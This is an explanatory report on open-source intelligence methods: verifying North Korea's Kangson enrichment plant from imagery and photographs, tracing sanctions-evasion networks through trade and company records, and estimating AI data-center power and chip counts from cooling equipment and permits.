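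The tip about a location came from a defector, who told South Korea that he had worked near an enrichment plant but, Albright notes, did not claim to have worked in it. South Korea treated the story as unconfirmed and had passed it to allied governments by about 2016. Albright heard about the site from officials and published the name "Kangsong" in May 2018, without knowing exactly where the site was. He expected somebody to leak the story and leave out the doubts. In his view, The Washington Post did that a few weeks later, in an article that spelled the name "Kangson".

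Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the James Martin Center started searching after the May report. Kangsong turned out to be a common place name, and none of the Kangsongs on the center's map fitted, according to Gudbergsdottir's account for Middlebury. The other spelling, Kangson, was more useful because it was the Japanese colonial-era name for Chollima, an industrial district near Pyongyang. The team also worked out where state media had filmed North Korea's leaders visiting factories in that area. Lewis eventually picked out a large walled building, and the center bought sharper images of it.

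On July 13, Ankit Panda reported in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, that US intelligence sources had confirmed this building was the one they called Kangson. American agencies had been monitoring it for more than a decade. Confirming the location did not show that they were right about what was inside. The article called the site North Korea's first covert enrichment plant, chiefly on the word of an anonymous US official, but Lewis said in the same article that the team couldn't tell whether it was an enrichment plant.

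Governments also disagreed about whether the building was a centrifuge plant. Albright found the United States the most confident that it was, while another government told him the building was not consistent with one. That August, the IAEA reported that the building's size and infrastructure were "not inconsistent with" enrichment, which Albright called a weak endorsement.

### Enrichment plant or machine shop?

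38 North published two articles disputing the identification. In August 2018, Michael Madden's *Much Ado About Kangson* suggested that the building was an extension of a missile factory two miles away. In December 2020, *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* made a more technical case that it was a workshop for centrifuge parts. The second article still accepted that North Korea probably had another enrichment plant outside Yongbyon.

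Almost everyone agreed that the building belonged to some military industry. A visible feature could therefore help show what the building was for only if it would look different at an enrichment plant than at a machine shop. Walls, a large hall and a warm roof would look much the same at both.

| Feature | Case for enrichment | Case for a factory | How well it separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
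| Security | Walls, a checkpoint and enclosed housing for workers | No outer checkpoints; a highway 1.4 km away | Poorly: North Korean arms factories have walls too |
| Size | About 5,500 square meters, room for roughly 6,000 centrifuges on one floor | Machine shops use similar halls | Poorly |
| Snow melting on the roof | Heat inside the building in winter | Any working factory may be warm | Very poorly |
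| Height and two rows of windows | Possibly two floors of centrifuges | A heavy upper floor above workshops | Fairly well, if builders avoid putting centrifuges on two floors |
| Cooling units | Possible cooling towers 100 meters away | None found on the building, unlike at Yongbyon | Well, if the centrifuges need chilled air |
| Trucks | A plant that kept breaking down and needed new machines | Ordinary deliveries | Fairly well |
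| Uranium cylinders | Satellites could easily miss a delivery | Nobody had reported any | Well, but only with frequent images |

One of the more striking details in the press coverage was that the plant's roof was bare while neighboring roofs were covered in snow. Albright noted that Lewis and The Diplomat presented this only as a sign of significant military or industrial work. The site's security was also inconclusive. Albright thought the three fenced zones suited a secret enrichment plant, whereas Madden thought the same fences looked like an ordinary factory gate.

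The lack of cooling units was a better reason to doubt that the building was an enrichment plant. The known enrichment plant at Yongbyon had them, and so did Pakistan's plant at Kahuta, where North Korea's centrifuge design came from. That design, the P2, needs a room kept at around 20 degrees Celsius, and North Korean summers are hot. But this objection holds only if the building contained P2 centrifuges. Some other designs have water pipes around each machine and depend less on chilled air.

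The argument about floors also assumed that the building was designed for centrifuges. Centrifuges stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms to limit vibration, and 38 North thought the pads would be too heavy for an upper story. It thought centrifuges were unlikely on the ground floor too, because an earthquake could bring the floor above down on them. Specialists had told Albright that two floors of centrifuges would be a severe challenge for a country building its first plant. But he raised the possibility that North Korea had put up the building for another purpose and converted it later, in which case its odd height would mean little.

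Probably the strongest evidence against enrichment was the lack of uranium deliveries. 38 North calculated that a plant of this size at full capacity would move 40 to 60 large cylinders a year, or about one a week. A commercial satellite could easily miss them, but a United Nations panel reported in 2020 that the governments watching the site, which presumably had far better coverage, had not noticed any. Outside analysts could not check this report.

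### Photographs from inside

On September 13, 2024, North Korean state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Un touring an enrichment plant, the first pictures of North Korean centrifuges seen outside the country. The captions did not give a location, but the photographs made the function of the rooms obvious, so analysts only had to work out which building contained them.

Builders started an annex at Kangson in February 2024 and finished the outside by early April, according to the IAEA, so satellites could photograph the frame before the roof went on. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center told NK Pro that the wall outlines in one picture "line up well with the new construction" (*North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*, 2024). Lewis called the annex's odd shape and its unusual columns and beams a "strong match" (The Independent, *North Korea inadvertently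 gives away location of nuclear weapons facility*). He also matched the larger hall in the photographs to the main building, using a 2002 satellite image that showed the building's interior columns before the roof covered them.

Column spacing is much better evidence than a wall or a warm roof, because few buildings share the same irregular arrangement of supports. Still, a country can build from the same plans twice, so a match may show only that two buildings share a design, not that they are the same building. The annex is therefore more convincing evidence than the main hall, since it had an unusual shape and was new when Kim was reportedly inspecting an expansion of the plant.

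Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA who contributed to the 2020 study, was not persuaded. He told Radio Free Asia (*Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*, 2024) that the annex had partitions suited to offices, storage and workspaces. He repeated the point about earthquakes and suggested that Kim had visited a third plant that outsiders had not found. Jacob Bogle, a private imagery analyst, agreed with Lewis that the site was Kangson, but he thought the annex was for supporting equipment, not more centrifuges.

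Other specialists disagreed about whether the pictures came from Yongbyon. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) tentatively placed the larger hall there. A few days later, Hecker and Robert Carlin, another member of the 2010 Stanford group, wrote in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that the plant was "almost certainly outside Yongbyon". Hecker had visited the Yongbyon hall in 2010 and remembered different centrifuges with less piping. He and Carlin described Kangson as still in dispute.

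Both articles interpreted the extra pipes as cooling coils, which matters for the earlier argument about air conditioning. If Kangson already had machines with these coils when analysts were looking for cooling units on its walls, the absence of those units would have been much weaker evidence. It isn't publicly known when North Korea installed the machines.

### A near-copy at Yongbyon

Satellite images from December 2024 showed a grid of holes for pillars at Yongbyon, and by the end of May 2025 builders had finished the outside of a large building there. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reported that it measured about 120 by 47 meters, close to the 116 by 47 meters of the main building at Kangson, and had a similar central hall surrounded by rows of offices. The article said the pillars were probably for a suspended floor that would protect centrifuges from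 vibration. Four and a half years earlier, 38 North had cited an upper floor as a reason to doubt that Kangson held centrifuges, but the 2025 article called Kangson a "suspected uranium enrichment facility".

The IAEA's wording had also changed. In August 2024 the agency said only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the known plant at Yongbyon. In June 2025 its director, Rafael Grossi, referred without qualification to "the Kangson enrichment plant" when he compared the new building to it.

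Lewis and Lair thought the new building might be an enrichment plant largely because it resembled Kangson, so it would have been circular to cite it as a second such building at a nuclear center in support of their view of Kangson. Their one comparison that didn't have this problem was the length of Kangson's central hall, which is 93 meters, the same as the first two centrifuge halls at Yongbyon and the original ones at Kahuta.

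State media published photographs of Kim's visit to another enrichment plant on June 3, 2026, which confirmed the new building's purpose. VERTIC, a London nonprofit that studies how to verify arms agreements, matched them to the new hall at Yongbyon. The IAEA agreed, and in an August report described centrifuges on both floors. The report, covered in the Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), also mentioned signs that enrichment had begun in the Kangson annex in January. That would fit the 2024 photographs, in which some centrifuges were not yet connected.

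North Korea is evidently willing to put centrifuges on two floors, since it did so in a building that closely resembles Kangson. This badly weakens the 2020 argument about floors but doesn't quite refute it, because Albright's specialists doubted that a beginner could use two floors, and North Korea had two more decades of experience by then.

Kangson is very probably an enrichment plant today, but the evidence for its early years is weaker. The photographs show what was there in 2024, and the January 2026 start applies only to the annex. If North Korea converted an old machine shop into the plant, that would explain most of what Heinonen and his colleagues noticed. However, the purchases of 2002 and 2003 and the length of the hall suggest that the builders planned for centrifuges from the start.

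The IAEA's agreement is not proof either, because the agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, including the same state photographs. In its latest statement, on November 18, Grossi reported that the original Yongbyon plant had been extended again. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists three places where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium: Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. Heinonen may be right that there was a third site, even if he was wrong about which one Kim was touring in 2024.

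Analysts can know what a building is for and still be far off about its output. VERTIC's analysts compared photographs with satellite images, built 3D models of the halls and used repeating reflections on the machines to help count them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet*. They estimated that the new Yongbyon hall held 9,184 centrifuges in 28 cascades, as Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* reports. Another expert, cited in 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026), also counted 28 cascades but only about 4,600 centrifuges. The two estimates differ only in the number of centrifuges per cascade, which is 328 in the first and about 164 in the second.

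A year before the photographs, Lewis and Lair offered three scenarios for the building, and the middle one was also 28 cascades. The match was partly luck, because they used the floor area of a single story. They expected a plant of that size to make 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, about half of VERTIC's 160. The IAEA could not confirm the number of centrifuges, their performance or how much they run, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). Performance could matter more than the count. Carlin and Hecker warned that if North Korea had made its original rotors from aluminum instead of a special high-strength steel, the usual estimates of its capacity would be four times too high.

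At both Natanz and Kangson, someone with a human source supplied the rough location, and analysts then checked the claim against satellite imagery. Such tips are often wrong. One government gave Albright the names of four supposed North Korean centrifuge plants, all from defectors, and Kangson wasn't among them. Analysts took only about four months to check the claim about Natanz, because a satellite had photographed the halls before they were covered. Kangson had been under a roof for fifteen years when its name became public, and the old construction images showed a layout that could fit an enrichment plant or something else. Analysts spotted the new hall at Yongbyon within months, apparently without a tip, but it was inside a nuclear complex that they were already photographing regularly.

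## How do trade and company records expose sanctions evasion?

North Korea builds its own weapons but buys many of the parts abroad, including ordinary switches and relays, as William Newcomb notes in his foreword to *Risky Business* (Thompson, 2017). Newcomb served on the United Nations panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea's agents leave records abroad when they buy these parts, so analysts who cannot see inside its centrifuge halls can look for its suppliers instead.

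### From one shipment to a network

Analysts often start with the customs record of a single shipment. They look up the recipient in a company register, then search for other firms with the same director, address or contact details. One director may lead to five more companies, each with its own shipments to look up. Analysts later used the same method to trace restricted AI chips.

A detail shared by several companies is good evidence of a link between them only if it is rare. Hong Kong requires every company to have a secretary, and many firms hire an agency for this and give its address as their own, so hundreds of unrelated companies can share one address. A private email address is much better evidence. Thompson found one on the filings of just four Chinese companies, two of which belonged to a coal importer and two to a trader with links to an arms shipment, but he said the match did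 not prove that the importer and the trader were working together.

If the goods went by sea, the analyst can check whether the declared voyage took place. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and commercial firms collect and sell these signals. Crews can switch the transmitter off or enter false details, but a satellite image of the port may still show a ship of the right length and layout at the dock. Owners often change a ship's name and flag, but the hull's identification number never changes. Researchers used this number to recognize a cargo ship called the Victory 3 as the former MV Light, which the US Navy had stopped in 2011 on suspicion of carrying missile parts to Myanmar.

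### Dandong Hongxiang

The best-known investigation of this kind is *In China's Shadow* (2016), by C4ADS and the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a South Korean think tank. The researchers began with 39 cargo ships that the UN panel or NK News had linked to North Korea. A shipping database listed the ships' owners and managers, but listed a beneficial owner for only four. The researchers therefore looked up the companies in Asian registers, and then looked up every other company the same directors ran. They ended up with 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies. Of the companies, 160 were in Hong Kong, but C4ADS warns that this is partly because the Hong Kong register was easy to search.

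One of the original ships, the Pole Star, led to a Hong Kong company whose sole owner was Ma Xiaohong. She lived in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, and chaired a group of companies that openly advertised its trade with the North. Customs records from the data vendor Panjiva showed that her main company, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, traded $532 million of goods with North Korea between January 2011 and September 2015, with $361 million in imports and $171 million in exports.

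Much of this trade was probably legal, since UN sanctions in those years mainly covered weapons-related and luxury goods. The most suspicious entries were two shipments of aluminum oxide in September 2015, worth $253,219. Centrifuge builders use it to protect parts from corrosion, and it is on a Chinese list of goods that firms may not sell to North Korea, according to the Star-Advertiser's *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*, a reprinted New York Times article. But aluminum oxide also has many civilian uses, and C4ADS could not identify the final user.

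The group also had about ten ships. Tracking data for early 2016 showed one of them sailing regularly between the North Korean port of Nampo and coal terminals in China. Several others disappeared from the data for long periods, either because their crews had switched off the transmitters or the transmitters were broken.

### What the FBI already knew

On September 26, 2016, a week after C4ADS published its study, the United States announced charges against Ma, her company and three of its executives. The Treasury sanctioned them the same day, and prosecutors asked a court to seize the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*. The One Free Korea blog post *Treasury sanctions, DOJ indicts Chinese for violating N. Korea sanctions* said C4ADS and the Asan Institute had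 been the first to implicate them.

The court papers don't support this. An FBI agent swore the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) on August 3, nearly seven weeks before the study came out. By then the FBI had used search warrants to get the company's emails and bank statements. The complaint lists 22 front companies, 11 of which gave the same room in a Hong Kong office building as their address. Officers who went there in late June found another firm's nameplate by the door.

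The emails and bank statements revealed how deals were financed, which trade records could not. In 2009, for example, Dandong Hongxiang supplied a North Korean company with 17,700 tons of urea, a common fertilizer. The money came from Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, which the United States had just sanctioned for its links to weapons dealers. Two of Ma's front companies, one registered in Wales and one in England, then paid the supplier in Singapore in dollars that passed through American banks. The fertilizer was legal, and the customs record for the sale would have shown nothing else. The alleged crime was moving dollars through the United States for a sanctioned bank.

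The Chinese investigation also came before the study. Police in Liaoning, Dandong's province, had announced it a few days earlier, and an American official told The New York Times that two visits to Beijing by Justice Department staff had prompted it. The same official already expected the US charges. C4ADS may have shared its findings privately before publication, and Newcomb wrote that its work had helped bring sanctions violators to justice. But he was also a C4ADS fellow, and the complaint relies on evidence that C4ADS could not have obtained.

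The study is more impressive as a test of the method. In a four-month project, researchers with no legal powers worked from a list of ships to a company that the FBI was secretly investigating. They also named two of the 22 front companies, Fanwell and Win Trade Worldwide, and found in the Hong Kong register that both belonged to Zhou Jianshu, one of the executives the FBI had charged. The complaint is useful for checking the study's results, although it contains allegations rather than a court's findings.

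Myers (2018) wrote in The New York Times that Ma's companies had handled a fifth of all trade between China and North Korea by 2010, a claim the complaint also quotes from a company marketing presentation. The trade in Panjiva's records works out at about $112 million a year, less than 2 percent of the $7.6 billion that North Korea traded with all countries in 2014. The years differ and Ma's other firms traded too, but the gap is large enough to make the company's claim doubtful.

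China was less willing to punish Ma than the first announcement suggested. The authorities froze the company shares held by Ma and three colleagues, but later released the colleagues' shares. In January 2018, the government told Myers that it had found no evidence of direct involvement in North Korea's nuclear missile program, though it was still investigating "economic crimes." Some of Ma's businesses in Dandong were still open. When an American grand jury indicted Ma and the others in July 2019, China objected to the United States applying its laws to Chinese firms, as it had in 2016 (Wu and Lee, 2019, *China says opposes US long-arm jurisdiction following Chinese firm's indictment*).

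### Would sanctioning a few companies be enough?

Thompson, the main researcher on the first study, next looked at all reported trade between China and North Korea. He found that only 5,233 Chinese companies took part between 2013 and 2016, while 67,163 exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. The ten largest importers bought just under 30 percent of North Korea's exports to China in 2016, and one coal company, Dandong Zhicheng Metallic Material, bought 9 percent. Many of the largest firms shared directors, shareholders or contact details. Thompson argued that sanctioning several central firms at once could, in theory, bring down the whole overseas system.

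His figures don't establish this. They also mean that firms outside the top ten bought more than 70 percent of the goods. A firm's size is a poor guide to its importance for weapons, because a small trader could handle a vital component while the biggest dealt only in coal. The records cover only reported trade, so they leave out smugglers, who are most likely to take over when a large firm has to stop.

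The US Treasury sanctioned Dandong Zhicheng and its owner, Chi Yupeng, in August 2017. According to the data company Sayari, another firm in which Chi held 85 percent later shipped more than $500,000 of chemicals and plastics to six countries, none of them North Korea. US rules also block companies that a sanctioned person mostly owns, but a customer in India or the Netherlands would have had to look up the firm's owner to know it was blocked. In 2020, US prosecutors accused employees and agents of a North Korean bank of using more than 250 front companies to process at least $2.5 billion between 2013 and 2020.

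Front companies are cheap to replace. Nearly a quarter of the Hong Kong firms in the first C4ADS study had share capital of one Hong Kong dollar, about 13 US cents. Zhou bought some of his from a broker, choosing seven names from a list of 26. The people running these companies are harder to replace. Fan Mintian, a Chinese shipping manager, co-owned the company operating the MV Light when the US Navy stopped it. He later appeared in the records of the Jie Shun, a ship that Egypt seized in 2016 with 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades aboard. This supports Thompson's view that the same few people keep reappearing, but it also shows that Fan stayed in business after UN reports named him.

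North Korea's reported exports to China collapsed after 2017. *China-DPRK Trade* (Haggard and Zhang, 2024) links the collapse mainly to UN bans on whole categories of goods, including coal, seafood and textiles. The bans applied to every firm, so the collapse reveals little about the effect of sanctioning only a few. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 because of COVID, which makes the later figures even harder to interpret.

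In *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*, Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND tried more systematically to identify the most important firms and people. They mapped the evasion network mainly from 12 years of UN panel reports, then used network analysis to rank targets by how much their removal would have disrupted it. Authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in transport and procurement, and close to two-fifths of those that earned money. The team estimated that authorities may have needed to sanction close to 100 more targets.

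Thompson was partly right that the network was small enough to attack, since a hundred is a manageable number. But a hundred is far more than a few companies, and the estimate could be too low. The UN panel could report only the activity it had detected, and a map of past activity can't show whom North Korea would have recruited next. Nobody has tested the idea by sanctioning all the best targets at once.

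Reported trade has since recovered, mostly through the same border province. Sino-NK's *Business as Usual* (2025) put Liaoning's trade with North Korea at 8.15 billion yuan ($1.15 billion) for the first ten months of 2025, about 54 percent of China's total. Sino-NK's *Wigs, Eyelashes, and Ore* (2026) put it at 7.4 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than three times the figure a year earlier. These totals include legal trade, so they don't measure evasion. In 2023, more than half of North Korea's reported exports to China were in the category that includes wigs and false eyelashes, which the UN has not banned.

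### Project Sandstone

RUSI, the London think tank, investigated the same networks in its Project Sandstone series. *Project Sandstone Report 1* examines the companies behind the Jie Shun. The next report found that Chinese nationals connected with that ship had further links to North Korean networks, and describes attempts to register North Korean ships under other countries' flags. *Project Sandstone Report 4*, written with The Times, follows the trail to companies in the United Kingdom. Anyone who checked only the flag or the country of registration would have missed the connection to North Korea.

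*Project Sandstone Report 7*, by Byrne, Byrne and Somerville, returned to Dandong. It found that 150 companies there handled $2.9 billion of North Korean trade between 2014 and 2017, almost a quarter of the country's total, according to VOA (2020). The Financial Times' *Kim Jong Un's dependence on China grows as virus hits economy* (2020) gave lower figures from the same report, about $2.7 billion and 20 percent. Either way, the trade was concentrated in one city but spread over many more firms than Thompson's top ten.

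News reports differed on whether the trade was legal. NK News' *How a small Chinese city exploded into a major port* described the whole $2.9 billion as "illegal shipments." Joe Byrne, who co-wrote the report, told VOA only that UN sanctions would now prohibit much of it. Most of the bans date from 2016 and 2017, so a load of coal that was lawful in 2014 could have been a violation three years later. Some of the firms do seem to have broken the rules. In The Telegraph's *China complicit in bypassing UN sanctions to launder North Korean money* (2020), Byrne said several had kept importing coal and iron as the limits tightened. An analyst has to check the date and product of each shipment against the rules in force that day, and a four-year total of a company's trade shows neither.

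### Western parts in Russian weapons

RUSI has also traced the foreign electronics in Russian weapons that Ukrainian forces captured or shot down. *Silicon Lifeline*, published in August 2022, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components in 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles and electronic-warfare equipment. Most of the parts came from American companies.

A chip from a missile usually carries its maker's mark and a part number, and often a code for the date of manufacture. The maker may be able to say which distributor bought that batch, and customs records can show who was bringing the same type of part into Russia. Customs entries rarely give serial numbers, so analysts can usually name likely suppliers but not the one who sold a particular chip. The chip may also have reached Russia before the controls began. A date code from after the controls began rules that out,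 but the maker may still have sold the chip lawfully to a distributor who resold it.

Many of the later shipments went through Hong Kong. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, counted 55 Hong Kong companies that sent Russia at least $55 million of sanctioned critical goods between the start of 2024 and February 2025. That is far too little to show up in national totals, since Russia imported $125 billion of goods from China and Hong Kong in 2023. Hong Kong's government says it enforces only UN sanctions, and the UN has none on Russia, so these exports may not break Hong Kong law.

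Analysts can still put pressure on the manufacturers. B4Ukraine, a coalition of nonprofits, uses customs data on the Western content of Chinese exports to Russia and has contacted more than 200 companies about the risks of doing business there.

### False labels, missing countries and mistaken identities

Trade records contain what people declare to customs, and smugglers make false declarations. The crew of the ship Jie Shun had hidden 132 tons of weapons under 2,300 tons of iron ore. Tracking data correctly showed the ship leaving Nampo in June 2016 and making no other stops before Egypt seized it near the Suez Canal, so an analyst who used the data only to confirm the voyage would have found nothing wrong.

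Even a correct product code may not identify the goods, because most codes are broad. In June 2016 a Dandong company sent North Korea $790,000 of goods under the code for radio navigation equipment. Specialists at the James Martin Center told Thompson that the code might cover car navigation systems and possibly missile guidance devices. Another category has a title that begins with "nuclear reactors", but it also covers boilers and ordinary machinery, so Haggard and Zhang warn against treating it as a sign of nuclear trade.

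Trade with a country sometimes disappears from published data. After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, China's customs office moved several months of trade with the North into a category called "Other Asia, Not Elsewhere Specified." Haggard and Zhang also cite an estimated $500 million of crude oil that China left out of its figures in 2014 or 2015. For most countries, analysts can check the exporter's figures against the importer's, but North Korea publishes none. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) accused China of knowingly misreporting where sanctioned oil came from. Governments can also close their registers.

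Names are another common source of error, especially when a database gives a Chinese name only in Latin letters, because many different Chinese names share the same Latin spelling. C4ADS found a ceramics firm whose owner was also called Ma Xiaohong, written with the same Chinese characters, but said it needed more evidence that she was the same person. Sayari judged that a Chinese trader and a front company's director with matching names were probably one man, because the name was fairly uncommon and both records pointed to the same city. That is a reasonable lead, but a bank that closed the trader's account because of it could be punishing a stranger. A matching identity number or full home address would be much stronger evidence.

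Even prosecutors can misjudge which law a shipment or payment has broken. Thompson used Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore company that had moved money for North Korean firms, as one of his model cases of sanctions evasion. In May 2017 Singapore's High Court upheld Chinpo's conviction for transferring money without a license but overturned its conviction for breaching UN sanctions. The payments were undisputed, but the court ruled that prosecutors had not proved the money could reasonably have been used to help North Korea's nuclear program directly.

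## How can an AI data center be measured from outside?

A large AI data center is much easier to find than a front company, because its owner has often announced it. Working out how much computing capacity it holds is harder. Epoch AI, the research group behind the data center hub, has published the most detailed public estimates. By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers. It counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometers.

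Its analysts count the cooling machines in a satellite image, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out how much computing equipment would produce that heat. They then infer how many chips that much power could run. Each step adds some error, and the step from power to chips hardly depends on the image.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that its leads usually come from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media rather than from satellite images. For example, Epoch AI's staff learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they looked over the area in Google Earth, noticed a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts who found China's later silo fields had also worked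 from a shape they already knew. Epoch AI's staff found other sites by luck. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they came across one belonging to Amazon and another belonging to Microsoft.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find data centers from images alone, because the main halls look like many other big flat-roofed buildings. Epoch AI's discoveries don't contradict this, because it searched only one county in Mississippi and one business park in Ohio.

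AI data centers look different from warehouses because they pack so much power into so little space. One rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air can't carry that much heat away, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large machines outside the building then release the heat into the atmosphere.

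This cooling equipment, the rows of backup generators and the substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. None of the three is enough alone, because many factories have substations and hospitals have backup generators.

Even a very large site may lack one of the three. SemiAnalysis, the commercial research firm, pointed out that an image of Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, showed no substation or gas turbines. xAI was generating the power across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Where the substation is indoors, as it often is in China, cables still come out of the building.

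### What permits and companies reveal

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit documents list the number of generators planned and the power of each. Plans for one of the Project Rainier data centers, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 emergency diesel generators. Owners often install enough backup power to cover the site's peak load, so their total power gives a rough idea of the site's size. But some install far less, especially at the largest AI sites, so an analyst who relied only on the generators would underestimate those sites.

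Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Images can't show any of this before builders clear the land. But plans change. The developer Crusoe cut its planned data center at Goodnight, Texas, from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

Companies publish useful numbers about their data centers. Crusoe disclosed the power capacity and number of chips for the data center it built for OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas. Elon Musk has posted details of xAI's sites on X. Company figures may be the most precise available, but companies have reasons to exaggerate, so Epoch AI compares the figures with images and permits.

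### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group wants to know a site's power first, because it can then estimate the computing and the cost. It often has little direct information about power, so it looks at the cooling machines, which stand outdoors where anyone can count them.

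Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a machine can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

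The first formula includes the cooling overhead because the cooling machines also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, not just from computers. Power usage effectiveness is normally the total energy a data center uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. The peak version uses power capacity instead of energy, and it is usually a little higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak value of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

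Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling estimate. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton," or 4,396 watts of heat. The towers' capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or about 212 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the model's figure.

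This is impressive, but it confirms only the estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each finished building 79 megawatts of IT power, less than two-fifths of the cooling capacity. The ordinary overhead for lighting and power supplies is much too small to explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers, or the building may also contain computers that don't run AI. An analyst who had only the image and the formula would have put the IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

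### From megawatts to chips

The next formula converts power into a number of chips:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment. With both included, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, on xAI's first Memphis site, allows 139 megawatts for the first 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts each, about double what the chip draws alone.

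To convert chips into H100-equivalents, analysts multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed and divide by the top speed of an H100. Epoch AI uses speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that it believes developers use in most of the largest training runs. An H100's top speed in this format is 1.979 quadrillion operations a second. These speeds are theoretical maximums from data sheets, and real programs run slower.

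Colossus 2 is one of the few sites with published numbers for most of these steps. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centers, told investors in a securities filing that the first group of computers there had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power." Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as power for the servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the group equals 278,000 H100-equivalents.

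For most sites, nobody has published the type of chip. In those cases, Epoch AI makes an educated guess from its estimates of which chips each company owns, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia B200s.

Estimates of a data center's computing capacity depend heavily on which chips the analyst assumes it uses. Epoch AI lists each of the three finished buildings at Omaha at 79 megawatts, but it estimates that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000. The third opened about two years after the first, so Epoch AI assumes it has newer chips that do more work with the same power. An analyst who knew the exact power but assumed the wrong chip generation could be off by nearly a factor of three.

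Epoch AI also runs some risk of circular reasoning, because part of its information about who owns which chips comes from its own analysis of data centers, including everything it has on xAI's chips. The group says it avoids this by using only the ownership data that comes from other sources.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Product specifications suggest that a cooling machine's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

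Analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure. A site listed at 100 megawatts therefore probably has between 71 and 140 megawatts.

The 77-to-118 range probably overstates the cooling model's accuracy. The model's largest error was originally bigger, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model partly to fit the reference data. A stricter test would use sites that were not used in the adjustment. It is also unclear how accurate the model would be in a country where companies and regulators publish little, because the reference values depend on disclosures.

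Epoch AI estimates that xAI's first Memphis site has 340 megawatts of IT power and about 230,000 chips. When Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026, it announced similar figures of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. However, Epoch AI had taken its chip count from Musk's statements. An estimate based on the cooling equipment had a much wider range, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

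Substations can also give a clue to a data center's power. The Memphis utility had published a labeled satellite image of the site showing an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A third substation, built later, looked about as big as the 150-megawatt one, so the federation inferred that it had the same capacity. This matched the utility's figures, but it wasn't a blind prediction, because the image was from October 2025 and the utility had announced the extra 150 megawatts that May.

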